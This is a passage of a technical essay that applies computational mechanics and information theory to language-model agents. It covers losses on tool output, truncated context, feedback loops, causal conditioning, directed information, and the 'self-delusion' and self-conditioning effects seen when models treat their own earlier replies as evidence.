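None of these losses penalizes a network for extra memory. Developers usually pretrain a model before tuning it on replies, and predicting users and tools did lower the loss in pretraining. The model may retain much of what it learned then, so the table doesn't show what a trained network contains.

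Tuning can also weaken a model's ability to predict tokens that the loss excludes. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 records of agents working in a computer terminal. About 45% of the tokens in these records were terminal output. The tuned models predicted terminal output worse than the base models when the loss covered only the agents' own tokens, but kept this ability when the loss also covered the terminal output.

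The two kinds of tuning gave similar scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. Differences appeared after the researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to both. At 4 billion parameters, the model that had learned to predict the terminal solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% for the other. At 8 billion, it solved fewer tasks on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more with 16 attempts at each task (27.0% against 23.6%). The reported standard errors are about half a percentage point for a single attempt and just over one point for 16. They cover variation between attempts at the same tasks but not between training runs.

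Zhang and colleagues also tried training on the two objectives in sequence, first on the terminal output and then on the agents' actions. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter version solved 5.3% of tasks on a single attempt, no better than the model that had never trained on terminal output. Learning to predict the environment seems to help later only if training continues to reward it. The results are also evidence against a general rule that computing loss on tool results is seriously harmful. An agent has little opportunity to invent results if the software stops it at the end of each call and inserts the real ones.

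Other researchers score only some of the environment's tokens. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later responses to select which parts of an observation it should learn to predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that the next observation contains whatever the environment happens to reveal rather than what the agent needs to know before acting. Its alternative targets raised success rates by up to 6.3 percentage points over next-observation prediction. Both methods aim for a model between the joint ε-machine and the minimum needed to act well.

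The form of the loss can also affect whether the objective requires memory. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces −log p with 1 − p for observation tokens, to limit the influence of hard-to-predict tokens, and stops training on a token once the model is confident of it. Without that cut-off, a predictor minimises 1 − p by putting all its probability on the most likely token. Always predicting 1 would then be optimal for the Golden Mean Process, so the objective would require no memory (derived here).

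A separate network can also model the environment. In *ObsSpec*, Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict terminal output, so that an agent could start its next step before the real output arrived. The prediction matched the output exactly in 66.4% of attempts, and the system discarded any work based on a wrong prediction. The researchers kept training the predictor while the agent learned. This is useful even if the terminal's rules never change, because a better agent issues different commands, which may not appear in the predictor's earlier training data.

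### Turns of unequal length

The ε-transducer receives one symbol and emits one symbol at each step, but a ten-token question may lead to a three-hundred-token reply. One solution is to treat each whole turn as a symbol. The set of possible symbols becomes enormous, but the definitions still apply. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* models agents as machines that take one action per observation, but it also mentions a related option, letting a single step emit a string of any finite length.

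Another fix keeps the tokens separate and fills the gaps with blanks. The model outputs blanks while the user's message arrives, and it receives blanks while it writes. Blanks record a translator's wait in the same way.

The choice of time unit affects how much memory the channel appears to have. Suppose each message is eight random bits and the model repeats them back. If a turn is one symbol, this is the Identity Channel and needs no memory. If each bit is a symbol, the channel has to hold eight bits when the message ends, and one fewer after each bit of the reply (derived here). The zero in the copying example likewise counts only the memory carried from one pair to the next, not the memory needed while writing a reply. A complexity measured on transcripts is therefore meaningful only if the unit of time is stated.

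Both repairs preserve the text exactly, but replacing detailed tool results with broad categories, such as success and failure, does not. Ehrlich and colleagues find that such coarse-graining can mix the beliefs about two interacting agents that a predictor could otherwise track separately, and can force the predictor to use more dimensions.

### Truncated context

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software may drop the oldest tokens. The model is still a channel, but its outputs can then depend only on the tokens that remain. The complete record of inputs and outputs always contains enough information to implement the intended channel, but whether the most recent part does depends on the channel.

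No finite window always works for Barnett and Crutchfield's Odd Random channel, which is like the Odd NOT channel except that it outputs a random bit when the count of 1s is odd. While the inputs and outputs are all 1s, an observer who missed the start of the run can't tell whether the count is odd or even. With fair coin flips as input, a window of ten pairs contains only 1s about once in 33,000 steps (derived here). Longer windows fail less often.

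Real conversations can depend on a single old message, as when a user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a recipe a week later. Similarly, a command's output may depend on a file the agent edited long ago. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that an environment's state may be too large to fit into a prompt, so a fixed context can omit the evidence needed to predict the next result.

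The usual fix is to replace the old text with a summary. A summary loses nothing relevant if any two pasts with the same summary belong to the same causal state (derived here). This condition is hard to meet because two pasts belong to different causal states if even one possible future input would give them different output distributions, and whoever writes the summary does not know which questions will come.

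### Reasoning removed between turns

Many models write out reasoning before they reply, and some chat systems hide this text from the user or delete it before the next turn. Suppose a user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 100, planning to find it with yes-or-no questions. The model picks 37 in its reasoning, then replies that it is ready. The visible history contains the request and the reply but not the number.

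If the software hides the reasoning but keeps it in the context, the model's answers depend on information that the visible history lacks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) calls a transducer *predictive* if its internal states contain no information about the future that the observable history lacks. The model with its hidden 37 is not predictive in this sense. A researcher might find the number in the network's activations, although no causal state of the visible channel contains it. If the reasoning tokens are counted as outputs, they become part of the history, which then contains the number too.

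If the software deletes the reasoning, the model has to answer from the visible history alone. In principle, the user need not notice, because the complete visible history is always sufficient to reproduce a channel's behaviour. If all numbers were equally likely at the start, the model can answer yes or no to "Is it above 50?" with equal probability, then choose each later answer with the right probability given the answers so far (derived here). The practical difficulty is computing those probabilities. If the deleted text contained a long calculation instead of an arbitrary choice, the model may have to repeat it.

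Deleting earlier reasoning also affects training. Search-R1's training runs keep all the reasoning in the context until the final answer, so a system that deleted it after each search would use the model as a different channel from the one trained with the reward. In supervised tuning, a reply's own reasoning has to be present when the loss covers that reply and absent when it covers later ones, which is impossible in a single ordinary sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes splitting a conversation of N turns into N examples that each end in one reply. Developers could then delete the earlier reasoning from each example, so that the model trains on the histories it will receive in use.

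## Feedback: when past outputs determine the next inputs

In a conversation, the channel's past outputs affect its next inputs, unlike in the examples so far. Psychologists call this a perception-action cycle, and Barnett and Crutchfield propose modeling it as two ε-transducers, each taking the other's output as its input. The environment turns actions into observations. The agent uses those observations to build a model of its surroundings, and uses the model to decide what to do. Their paper only sketches the idea. Much of the mathematics it needs comes from communication engineering, where a sender may learn what the receiver has received before choosing the next symbol.

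Below, x is an action and y an observation, so x is the environment's input and y its output.

### The order of moves

When one transducer drives another without feedback, the probability of a joint step is the product of the two separate probabilities. In a loop, this product rule fails if each side responds to the other's current symbol. If the environment copies the current action, y_t = x_t, while the agent emits the opposite of the current observation, no pair of symbols satisfies both rules. If both sides copy, the pairs 0,0 and 1,1 both work, and the rules don't determine which occurs. Noise does not solve the problem. If each side is a noisy wire that flips its input with probability 1/4, the products for the four possible pairs add up to 1.25 instead of 1 (derived here).

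One side therefore has to emit its symbol before it receives the other's. Rosas and colleagues use a term from automata theory, *input-Moore*, for a transducer that first emits a symbol that depends only on its state, then uses the input to update the state. A *Mealy* transducer, also a term from automata theory, can respond to the current input. If at least one side of the loop is input-Moore, the products add up to 1, and the loop defines a proper process.

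We assume the agent moves first. At step t it chooses x_t based on the earlier actions and observations. The environment receives x_t and emits y_t, which can affect the agent's choices from x_{t+1} onwards. This matches the earlier convention that a channel's input arrives just before its output. If a user opens the conversation, the agent's first action is blank.

### The copying agent

In a simple example, the environment emits a fair coin flip at every step, whatever the agent does, so it is a channel with one causal state that produces one bit of randomness per step. The agent starts with the action 0 and then copies each flip as its next action, so that x_{t+1} = y_t. If the first three flips are 1, 0, 1, the first three actions are 0, 1, 0.

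Barnett and Crutchfield define a channel by the probabilities of its outputs given the entire input sequence. Ordinary conditioning on logs of the loop gives different probabilities. The actions 0, 1, 0 occur only when the first flip was 1 and the second was 0, so only the third flip is uncertain. Conditioning on these actions therefore gives the flips 1, 0, 1 a probability of 1/2, although their probability under the channel itself is 1/8. In a log of n steps, the flips contain n bits, but only one bit remains uncertain once the actions are known, and the environment looks like a deterministic machine that outputs the agent's actions one step ahead.

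The later actions are records of what the channel has already emitted, so it is a mistake to treat them as settings of the channel. If an experimenter had set the actions to 0, 1, 0 by hand, all eight sequences of three flips would have remained equally likely. The passive-observer assumption holds for this coin, since the agent's actions don't affect the flips. Ordinary conditioning still fails because the flips affect the actions.

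Communication engineers met the same problem. Under a standard textbook definition, a channel is memoryless if the probability of its outputs given its inputs equals the product P(y₁|x₁) P(y₂|x₂)… over the steps. According to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), a paper on information theory for language models, James Massey objected in 1990 that this factorisation cannot capture feedback. The coin has no memory, but it fails the definition in the copying loop, where the product is 1/8 and the ordinary conditional probability is 1/2 (derived here).

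### Causal conditioning

The repair is to condition each output only on the inputs that had arrived by then. *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) credits Gerhard Kramer with the notation for this *causal conditioning*, a double bar:

P(y₁…y_n ‖ x₁…x_n) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂) × … × P(y_n | y₁…y_{n−1}, x₁…x_n).

For the copying agent, every factor is 1/2, because earlier events give no information about the flip at step t. Any particular sequence of three flips therefore has probability 1/8, which is the correct value.

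The agent's side has a similar expression, with a delay of one step because the agent moves first. Each action depends on the earlier actions and the earlier observations. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, give the product formula that combines the two:

P(x₁…x_n, y₁…y_n) = P(x₁…x_n ‖ y₁…y_{n−1}) × P(y₁…y_n ‖ x₁…x_n).

The museum transcript's probability split in the same way, into one bracketed factor for each side. The ordinary chain rule, P(x) P(y | x), gives the same probability but splits it into different factors. For the actions 0, 1, 0 and the flips 1, 0, 1, it gives 1/4 × 1/2, which makes the agent look random and the coin look nearly predictable. The causal factorization gives 1 × 1/8, which matches a deterministic agent and a random coin (derived here).

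The definition of a channel's causal states still works in a feedback loop if the conditioning on future inputs is causal, as it is when someone sets the inputs from outside (derived here). Causal and ordinary conditioning agree when the inputs don't depend on the outputs, so the earlier examples are still correct. The method of calculating a channel's matrices from the joint ε-machine also remains valid, because it never uses later inputs.

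An experimenter who sets the actions by hand replaces the agent's factor in the product formula and leaves the environment's factor unchanged. Causal conditioning therefore predicts the result of the experiment, provided that the log records everything that influenced both the actions and the observations. Suppose instead that the agent sees each coin flip in advance and chooses the matching action, but the log doesn't record what the agent saw. Every observation in the log then equals the action just before it, so causal conditioning gives a match probability of 1, as if the actions controlled the coin (derived here). *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) connects causal conditioning to Judea Pearl's theory of interventions, which deals with such hidden influences. The paper uses information theory to restate Pearl's "back-door" criterion, a condition under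 which passive observation is enough to identify an effect.

### Directed information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. It is the same in both directions, so it can't separate the effect of actions on observations from the effect of observations on actions. Hans Marko took the first steps towards a directional measure in his work on two-way communication, which Tsur and colleagues summarise. He called the exchange between two systems a dialogue and applied his measures to the recorded behaviour of two monkeys.

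Massey's *directed information* from x to y builds on Marko's work. It adds up, over the steps,

I(x₁…x_t ; y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}).

Each term in the directed information from actions to observations measures how much the actions so far improve the prediction of the next observation, given the past observations. The sum in the other direction measures how much past observations improve the prediction of the next action. By Massey's conservation law, the two directed informations add up to the ordinary mutual information between the whole sequences if the second is delayed by one step.

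For n steps of the copying agent, the mutual information is n − 1 bits. Tsur and colleagues illustrate the conservation law with essentially the same pair of sequences, and they find that all n − 1 bits flow from the source of the flips to the copier and none flow back. In any loop of the kind described, ordinary conditioning understates the uncertainty about the observations by an amount equal to the directed information from observations to actions (derived here from the conservation law). For the copying agent, this uncertainty is n bits with causal conditioning and 1 bit with ordinary conditioning. The error is zero if the observations have no effect on the actions.

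### A loop that hides part of its channel

The copying agent can also drive the NOR channel, which outputs 1 if its last two inputs were both 0, and 0 otherwise. The policy is again x_{t+1} = y_t, so each output becomes the next input. The table compares the NOR channel with XNOR, which outputs 1 whenever its last two inputs are equal.

| Last two inputs | NOR output | XNOR output |
|---|---|---|
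| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Starting from 0, 0, the NOR loop's inputs repeat 0, 0, 1 forever. Starting from 1, 1, they run 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and then continue in the same cycle. The other two starting pairs are already part of that cycle. The pair 1, 1 can therefore occur only at the start, and it is the only pair after which NOR and XNOR differ. Once the loop is in the cycle, an XNOR channel would have produced the same log (all derived here).

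When the Golden Mean Process drove the NOR channel, the log lacked the pair 0, 0 because the source never produced it. In the loop, the channel also affects which pairs are missing, because NOR outputs 0 whenever the agent sends a 1, and the policy makes that 0 the next action. A longer log would contain no new pairs, since the loop repeats the same three steps.

The loop also shows a limit of directed information. The settled outputs repeat 0, 0, 1, so the last two outputs are enough to predict the next one. Knowing the actions adds nothing, so the directed information from actions to outputs is zero bits per step. Tsur and colleagues explain that one sequence does not Granger-cause another when the directed information from its past to the other is zero. By that standard the actions have no effect on the outputs, although the channel computes every output from them. Barnett and Crutchfield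 mention criticism of directed information and related measures as accounts of information flow, and expect ε-transducers to do better because they show the structure that carries the flow. Tsur and colleagues also report a proposal to use directed information to measure how much a language model's context influences the tokens it generates. A low value there might only mean that the earlier tokens already made the next one predictable.

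The highest rate of directed information that any policy can achieve does not depend on a particular choice of policy. Tsur and colleagues explain that, for a large class of channels with finitely many states, this maximum is the *feedback capacity*, the fastest rate at which a sender who sees the outputs can communicate reliably. The feedback capacity of the NOR channel is about 0.81 bits per step, compared with a rate of zero under the copying policy (derived here). If the channel is also unifilar, as an ε-transducer is, finding the best policy is a decision problem with a reward at each step, which researchers have solved with reinforcement learning when there are many possible symbols.

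### Whether the passive theory is enough

The agent and the environment together produce one sequence of pairs. Someone who records the loop without taking part in it is a passive observer, so the original theory applies to the sequence, and the joint ε-machine is its smallest optimal predictor. One could therefore accept everything above and still argue that the extension to channels is unnecessary.

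The argument is correct if the loop is stationary and the policy is fixed. The policy may be random and may depend on the whole history, as long as the rule doesn't change. A language model with frozen weights has such a policy, and if its users and tools are also stable, a passive theory of its transcripts can predict further transcripts as well as anything can. But one log may not show everything the loop can do. With the copying policy, an XNOR channel that starts from 1, 1 outputs 1s forever, and from any other start it enters the cycle 0, 0, 1. A mixture of these two behaviors can be stationary, but each run shows only one.

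The argument fails for a different policy. Suppose the agent still copies the last output but, with probability 1/100 at each step, sends the opposite bit. With the NOR channel, the pair 1, 1 then occurs about once in 300 steps, and the next output, a 0, normally ends the run of 1s. With the XNOR channel, two 1s in a row lead to more 1s until another random reversal, about 100 steps later on average, and the pair 1, 1 takes up a quarter of all steps (these figures are derived here). The two settled logs were identical before the change, so the joint ε-machine built from them could not have predicted which behaviour would follow. It has three states, one for each position in the cycle, and none allows a 1 to follow another 1. The ε-transducer of the NOR channel has only two states, but it specifies the output after 1, 1 and so predicts the new behaviour correctly.

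A log collected under one policy can sometimes be used to predict the loop under another. By the product formula, the new loop's distribution is the environment's factor, which stays the same, times the new agent's factor. The old log determines the environment's factor for any action that the old policy sometimes took after the same history. If the old policy sent fair coin flips to the NOR channel, for instance, its log would be enough to predict the loop under any policy. How much data this takes in practice is a separate estimation problem.

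The passive theory can handle a changing policy by enlarging the process to include whatever changes the policy, but it then covers only the policies that the process really produces. For example, if a coin toss decides at the start of each conversation which of two models will reply, the sequence of conversations is one process, and passive observation covers both models. Reinforcement learning, however, keeps replacing the policy with one that may take actions no earlier version took. Every update changes the joint process, while the environment's factor stays the same unless the actions also change the environment's rules. The same consideration applies to testing. Rosas and colleagues want to test AI agents in simulated worlds before deployment, so they leave the agent out of their definition of an environment.

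### Learning to predict by acting

Predicting under a given policy leaves open which policy an agent should use if it wants to learn. Barnett and Crutchfield compare their proposal with an earlier one by Still (2007), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*. There, a learner has a history h of what it has seen and possibly done. A model, possibly random, maps the history to an internal state s, and a policy maps it to an action a. The learner then predicts the observations z that follow the action. The best model and policy are those that maximise

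I(s, a ; z) − λ I(s ; h) − μ I(a ; h).

The first term is the information that the state and the action provide about what comes next. The other two measure how much of the history the model and the policy use, and λ and μ set the penalty for that memory. The objective includes no external reward, so it favours behaviour that makes the world informative to predict.

Still shows that the best policy balances two tendencies. It favours actions whose results the internal state predicts well, which the paper relates to control, and actions whose results differ from the average, which it relates to exploration. The tendency to explore remains when μ goes to zero and the policy becomes deterministic. In much of reinforcement learning, by contrast, exploration comes from choosing actions with some randomness.

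The NOR channel shows what this kind of exploration achieves (derived here), assuming that the learner predicts one output ahead and there is no penalty for using memory. If the learner always sends 1, the output is always 0, so predicting it perfectly gives 0 bits of information. The copying policy makes a third of the outputs 1s, all predictable, which gives 0.918 bits. Repeating the actions 0, 0, 0, 1 makes half the outputs 1s and gives one full bit, the most that a binary output allows. Yet this best policy never sends two 1s in a row, so it never tests whether the channel is NOR or XNOR. The derivation assumes that the learner already knows the probabilities of each outcome after each history and action. The learner seeks varied results and has no incentive to test a rule it may have wrong. Still's discussion of estimating the probabilities from data is mainly about avoiding overfitting.

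In this theory the causal states depend on the policy. Two histories are equivalent if the same future follows from each when the learner takes the action its policy prescribes there. In the NOR loop with the copying policy, the last action and output are 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0. The next output is 1 after 0,0 and 0 after the other two, so a learner predicting one step ahead puts 0,1 and 1,0 in the same state. The ε-transducer instead puts 0,0 and 0,1 together, because it groups histories by how the channel would respond to either next action, and that depends only on the last action (derived here).

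Barnett and Crutchfield call Still's proposal promising but "not grounded in a systematic approach to structure". That is somewhat harsh, because without actions its deterministic models exactly recover the causal states of the original computational mechanics. The criticism is fairer if it is about the environment, because Still's theory does not give the environment states that stay the same when the policy changes. Barnett and Crutchfield's coupled transducers do, but their sketch has no rule for choosing actions. Still's theory has such a rule, but only for one intervention at a time, and it leaves planning sequences of actions to later work.

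## When a model treats its own outputs as evidence

An agent that learns by acting has to update its beliefs after every step, and the right update depends on the information used to choose the action. A student who watches an experienced doctor prescribe an antibiotic can infer that the patient probably has a bacterial infection, but cannot infer this from prescribing the same drug as a guess. A language model trained on the doctor's records learns to infer an infection from a prescription, and it may keep doing so when it wrote the prescription itself.

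### Two belief updates

Suppose a speaker sees the environment's hidden state s and chooses an action x with probability π(x|s). The environment then emits an observation y and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(y, s′|x, s). An observer who sees only x and y starts with a belief b(s). The probability of the whole step is b(s) π(x|s) p(y, s′|x, s), so Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) ∝ Σ_s b(s) π(x|s) p(y, s′|x, s).

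The sign ∝ leaves out the usual division by the total over all s′.

Now suppose an agent chooses x itself, without seeing s. It chooses x with some probability q(x), which is the same for every s, so the division removes it. What remains is

b′(s′) ∝ Σ_s b(s) p(y, s′|x, s).

This is the same as the belief update for a channel. It still accounts for the effect of the action x on the environment, which p describes, but it no longer treats x as evidence about the state in which the agent chose it.

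The two updates agree if the speaker's choice depended only on the visible history. In that case π(x|s) is the same for every s and cancels, just as q(x) does. For example, an engineer who reads an error message in the transcript and acts on it gives the observer no extra information about the environment. The updates differ when the speaker knew something that the transcript omits.

An agent's past actions may reflect information that its present context omits. Suppose a coding agent reads a settings file and edits a program to match, and the software then drops the file's contents from the context. The edit is now evidence of what the file contained, so the agent should keep the factor π(x|s) (derived here). The rule to drop the factor applies to choices the agent made with no more information than it has now.

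### A failure that increases confidence

Suppose a file is available from two servers, A and B. One is reliable and completes 80% of requests, while the other completes 20%, and each is equally likely to be the reliable one. In the training transcripts, an engineer familiar with the servers picks the reliable one 90% of the time. The model has no information about which server is reliable, so it chooses at random. It picks A, and the request fails.

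With the observer's update, the weight for A being reliable is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the weight for B is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. The belief in A is therefore 0.09/0.13, or about 0.69. Without the middle factor, the weights are 0.10 and 0.40, and the belief in A is 0.20. The only new evidence is that a request to A failed, yet the observer's update raises the belief in A from its starting value of 0.5.

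Further failures make this worse. If the engineer's picks are independent of each other, each pick of A multiplies the observer's odds for A by 9, while each failure divides them by only 4 (derived here).

| Failed requests to A in a row | Belief in A, observer's update | Belief in A, correct update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The error also affects what the model does next. A model that imitates the engineer predicts which server the engineer would pick and then picks it. After one failure, it picks A again with probability 0.65 under the observer's update and 0.26 under the correct one. If A is the unreliable server, a model that has become confident in A may never recover, because further picks of A strengthen that belief on average. With the correct update, each request moves the belief towards the truth on average,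 whichever server the model picks (all derived here).

A network trained on the engineer's transcripts learns the observer's update because that update predicts the transcripts best. A larger network or more transcripts would only make it learn the update more exactly. Causal conditioning doesn't help, since the transcripts don't record what the engineer knew. Masking the engineer's choices from the loss doesn't help either, because those choices stay in the context when the network predicts the results.

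### The causal diagram

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains such delusions with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the box with the prize. Arrows run from the prize's location to both the expert's choice and what the expert finds, and another arrow runs from the choice to what the expert finds. The location is a *confounder*, a common cause of the other two variables.

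In records that omit the location, whoever opens a box always finds the prize. A model trained on them will open a box at random and predict with certainty that it holds the prize, although the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues calculate the correct value with Pearl's *do-operator*, which represents an action set from outside. It deletes the arrows into the action in the causal graph and keeps the arrows out of it. The choice of box can then affect the result without being evidence of the location. Deleting the arrow from the location to the action removes the factor π(x|s) from the belief update.

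We have to know whether the prize's location caused the expert's choice or the choice caused the location. If a host waited for the expert's choice and then put the prize in that box, the records would look the same, but a model that opened a box would be correct to predict that the prize was inside.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They ran each update three times, for twenty rounds. In one run where the imitator treated its past choices as evidence, it picked the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. Over the last five rounds of the three runs with this update, it picked the best machine 5 times out of 15, compared with 14 out of 15 when it didn't treat its choices as evidence. Three runs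 are too few to estimate how often an imitator gets stuck, but it can get stuck because, under the observer's update, even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds that the chosen machine is the best one rather than any given alternative (derived here).

In conversation, the hidden variable may be what the user intends or knows. By the same argument, a model should treat the user's words as evidence about that variable and its own words as interventions. Ortega and colleagues expect this to make little difference when the conversation reveals the hidden information anyway, but it can make a large difference when the conversation is ambiguous and the model can't find out more.

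### Learning from an expert who is present

Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* as a remedy. The agent predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden state, then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss compares the agent's prediction with this answer. The agent's actions remain in its memory, but it chose them without seeing the hidden state, so the network learns that they are not evidence about that state. The agent trains on the usual prediction loss for the environment's responses.

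Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network trained to the minimum loss treats its past actions as interventions. Its behaviour then amounts to *Thompson sampling*, which draws one hypothesis about the hidden state from the correct belief and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. In the server example, this gives the 0.26 probability of trying A again.

The method needs an expert who is available throughout training. If there are only recordings, the agent may take a different action from the recorded one, and the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to a recording that starts with the agent's action doesn't solve this, because the expert in it may have been acting on a different hidden state. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset with every possible interaction would have this problem, which they left unsolved.

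### Universal imitation

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds the same rule into an idealised agent. The agent considers every program in a broad class that could generate a complete interaction, including its own actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, as in Solomonoff's theory of universal prediction. Only the world's responses change the weights, and the agent draws each action from the weighted mixture of programs.

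This rule prevents delusions, but it also means that the agent can never use its own experience to tell apart two programs that predict the same responses and differ only in which actions they select. To learn how to act, the agent has to see someone else act in the same position. In Ortega's protocol, a coin toss decides whether the next action comes from the world or the agent. If it comes from the world, the agent treats it as evidence. The agent has to choose its continuation before it knows the result of the toss, so what it learns from the world's actions also applies when it has to act itself.

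Under these conditions, Ortega proves that the agent's expected divergence from what the world would have written is finite, even when one adds it up over an endless interaction. When there is only one right action at each point, the expected number of mistakes is at most

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ln(1/w),

where ρ is the chance that the agent writes and w is the initial weight of the program that describes the world. With a fair coin and a program of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 69 mistakes (derived here).

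No computer could run this agent, since its mixture isn't computable. The bound concerns imitation rather than reward or safety. The guarantee can also fail if the agent can detect whether it is about to act or observe. Chat software normally reveals this with the marker that opens the model's turn, so the theorem doesn't directly cover chat.

### Compounding imitation error

An imitator can also go wrong when nothing is hidden. Like the imperfect model of the Golden Mean Process, it may make a small error and reach a history outside its training data. This may lead to more errors, which take it further from that data, a problem called *compounding imitation error*. Suppose an agent makes its first mistake with probability 1/100 at each step and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of about 37 steps in the wrong place, whereas an agent that recovered at once would make an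 average of one mistake (derived here).

The DAgger method reduces this error by asking an expert what to do in the situations that the learner reaches. Ortega and colleagues explain how it differs from counterfactual teaching, which it resembles. A learner that already predicts the expert's actions exactly has little to gain from DAgger, but if the expert uses hidden information, the delusion persists no matter how good the learner is or how much data it has.

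A long task can fail for simpler reasons too. If a model's accuracy stays at 99% per step and it can't correct mistakes, its chance of a perfect run falls below one half after 69 steps. Later steps can also build on an earlier mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that omit a filter or use the wrong ID early on and then treat the result as correct. The answer can then be wrong even if every later step is done carefully. An experiment has to separate all of these effects to show that a model's mistakes make it more likely to make new ones.

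### Experiments with altered histories

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task for this purpose. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan and no outside knowledge. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't count twice.

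They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even for the best, the largest Qwen3 model, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

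To check whether longer contexts alone had caused the fall, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a controlled share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After a history with no errors, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length does have an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

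This case looks different from the server example because the prompt contains everything the model needs to know about the task, but the kind of author who is writing is still hidden. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors because it is trained to continue text in the most likely way. A small calculation (derived here) shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 95% of authors make errors 1% of the time and the other 5% make them half the time. Before seeing any errors, a reader should expect the next answer to be wrong with probability 0.03. After one error, the probability rises to 0.37, because the author is now probably one of the careless 5%. This is a sensible way to predict what someone else will write, but a model should not choose its own next answer this way.

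The experiment doesn't prove this explanation. A history full of wrong sums is also unlike most training data, so compounding imitation error predicts a fall in accuracy too. The effect persists in much larger models, which is some evidence against this alternative, since one might expect them to cope better with unusual text. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same Qwen3 models and reports that they stay accurate when counting up by one in conditions where they fail to keep a running total.

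The effect is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated agent failures for cases in which earlier mistakes led to similar ones. They estimate that these make up about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the cause of the first one remains.

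### Conversations with the model's replies removed

In more recent experiments, reported in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on coding, mathematics and four other kinds of task. A simulated user revealed the instructions a piece at a time. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

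The change raised scores by an average of 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 2,973 conversations. Because it also shortened the context, the researchers took a smaller set of conversations and repeated the replacement word until it was as long as the original reply. The gain on this set was 0.068 with the long replacement and 0.069 with the short one, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

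The average is small partly because earlier replies can help as well as harm. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the full instructions in one message, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. This figure probably overstates the harm, because they had chosen these conversations for their poor results and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by luck.

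When the experiment replays fixed user messages, those messages don't change in response to the model's replies. A real user might have noticed a wrong reply and corrected it, or been misled by it. The experiment leaves out both possibilities and measures only how the model responds to its own text.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports a much larger role for earlier replies. GPT-4o, used as a judge, attributed 70% to 90% of wrong final answers to the model's earlier replies. However, these cases include inherited mistakes, and a judge's attribution is weaker evidence than a replay with the suspected cause removed.

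### Why deleting the history is not a general cure

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they kept only the most recent turns in the context. This works for a running total because the last answer contains everything needed for the next step. It can fail when the model's actions have lasting effects. If an agent deletes the wrong file and the software removes the record of the deletion from the agent's history, the file is still missing and the agent has no record of why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes between a false record and an error that persists in the world, and notes that earlier work showed self-conditioning only with altered histories and no environment.

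The belief updates show why the distinction matters (derived here). The correct update drops π(x|s), the factor that would make the action count as evidence about s, but keeps p(y, s′|x, s), which describes the action's effects. Deleting the action from the history removes both factors, so the update also loses those effects.

Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results in Sinha and colleagues' task. The Gemma3 models did better in the early turns but used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises similar evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often correct an error once told where it is.

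### Training on the model's own outputs

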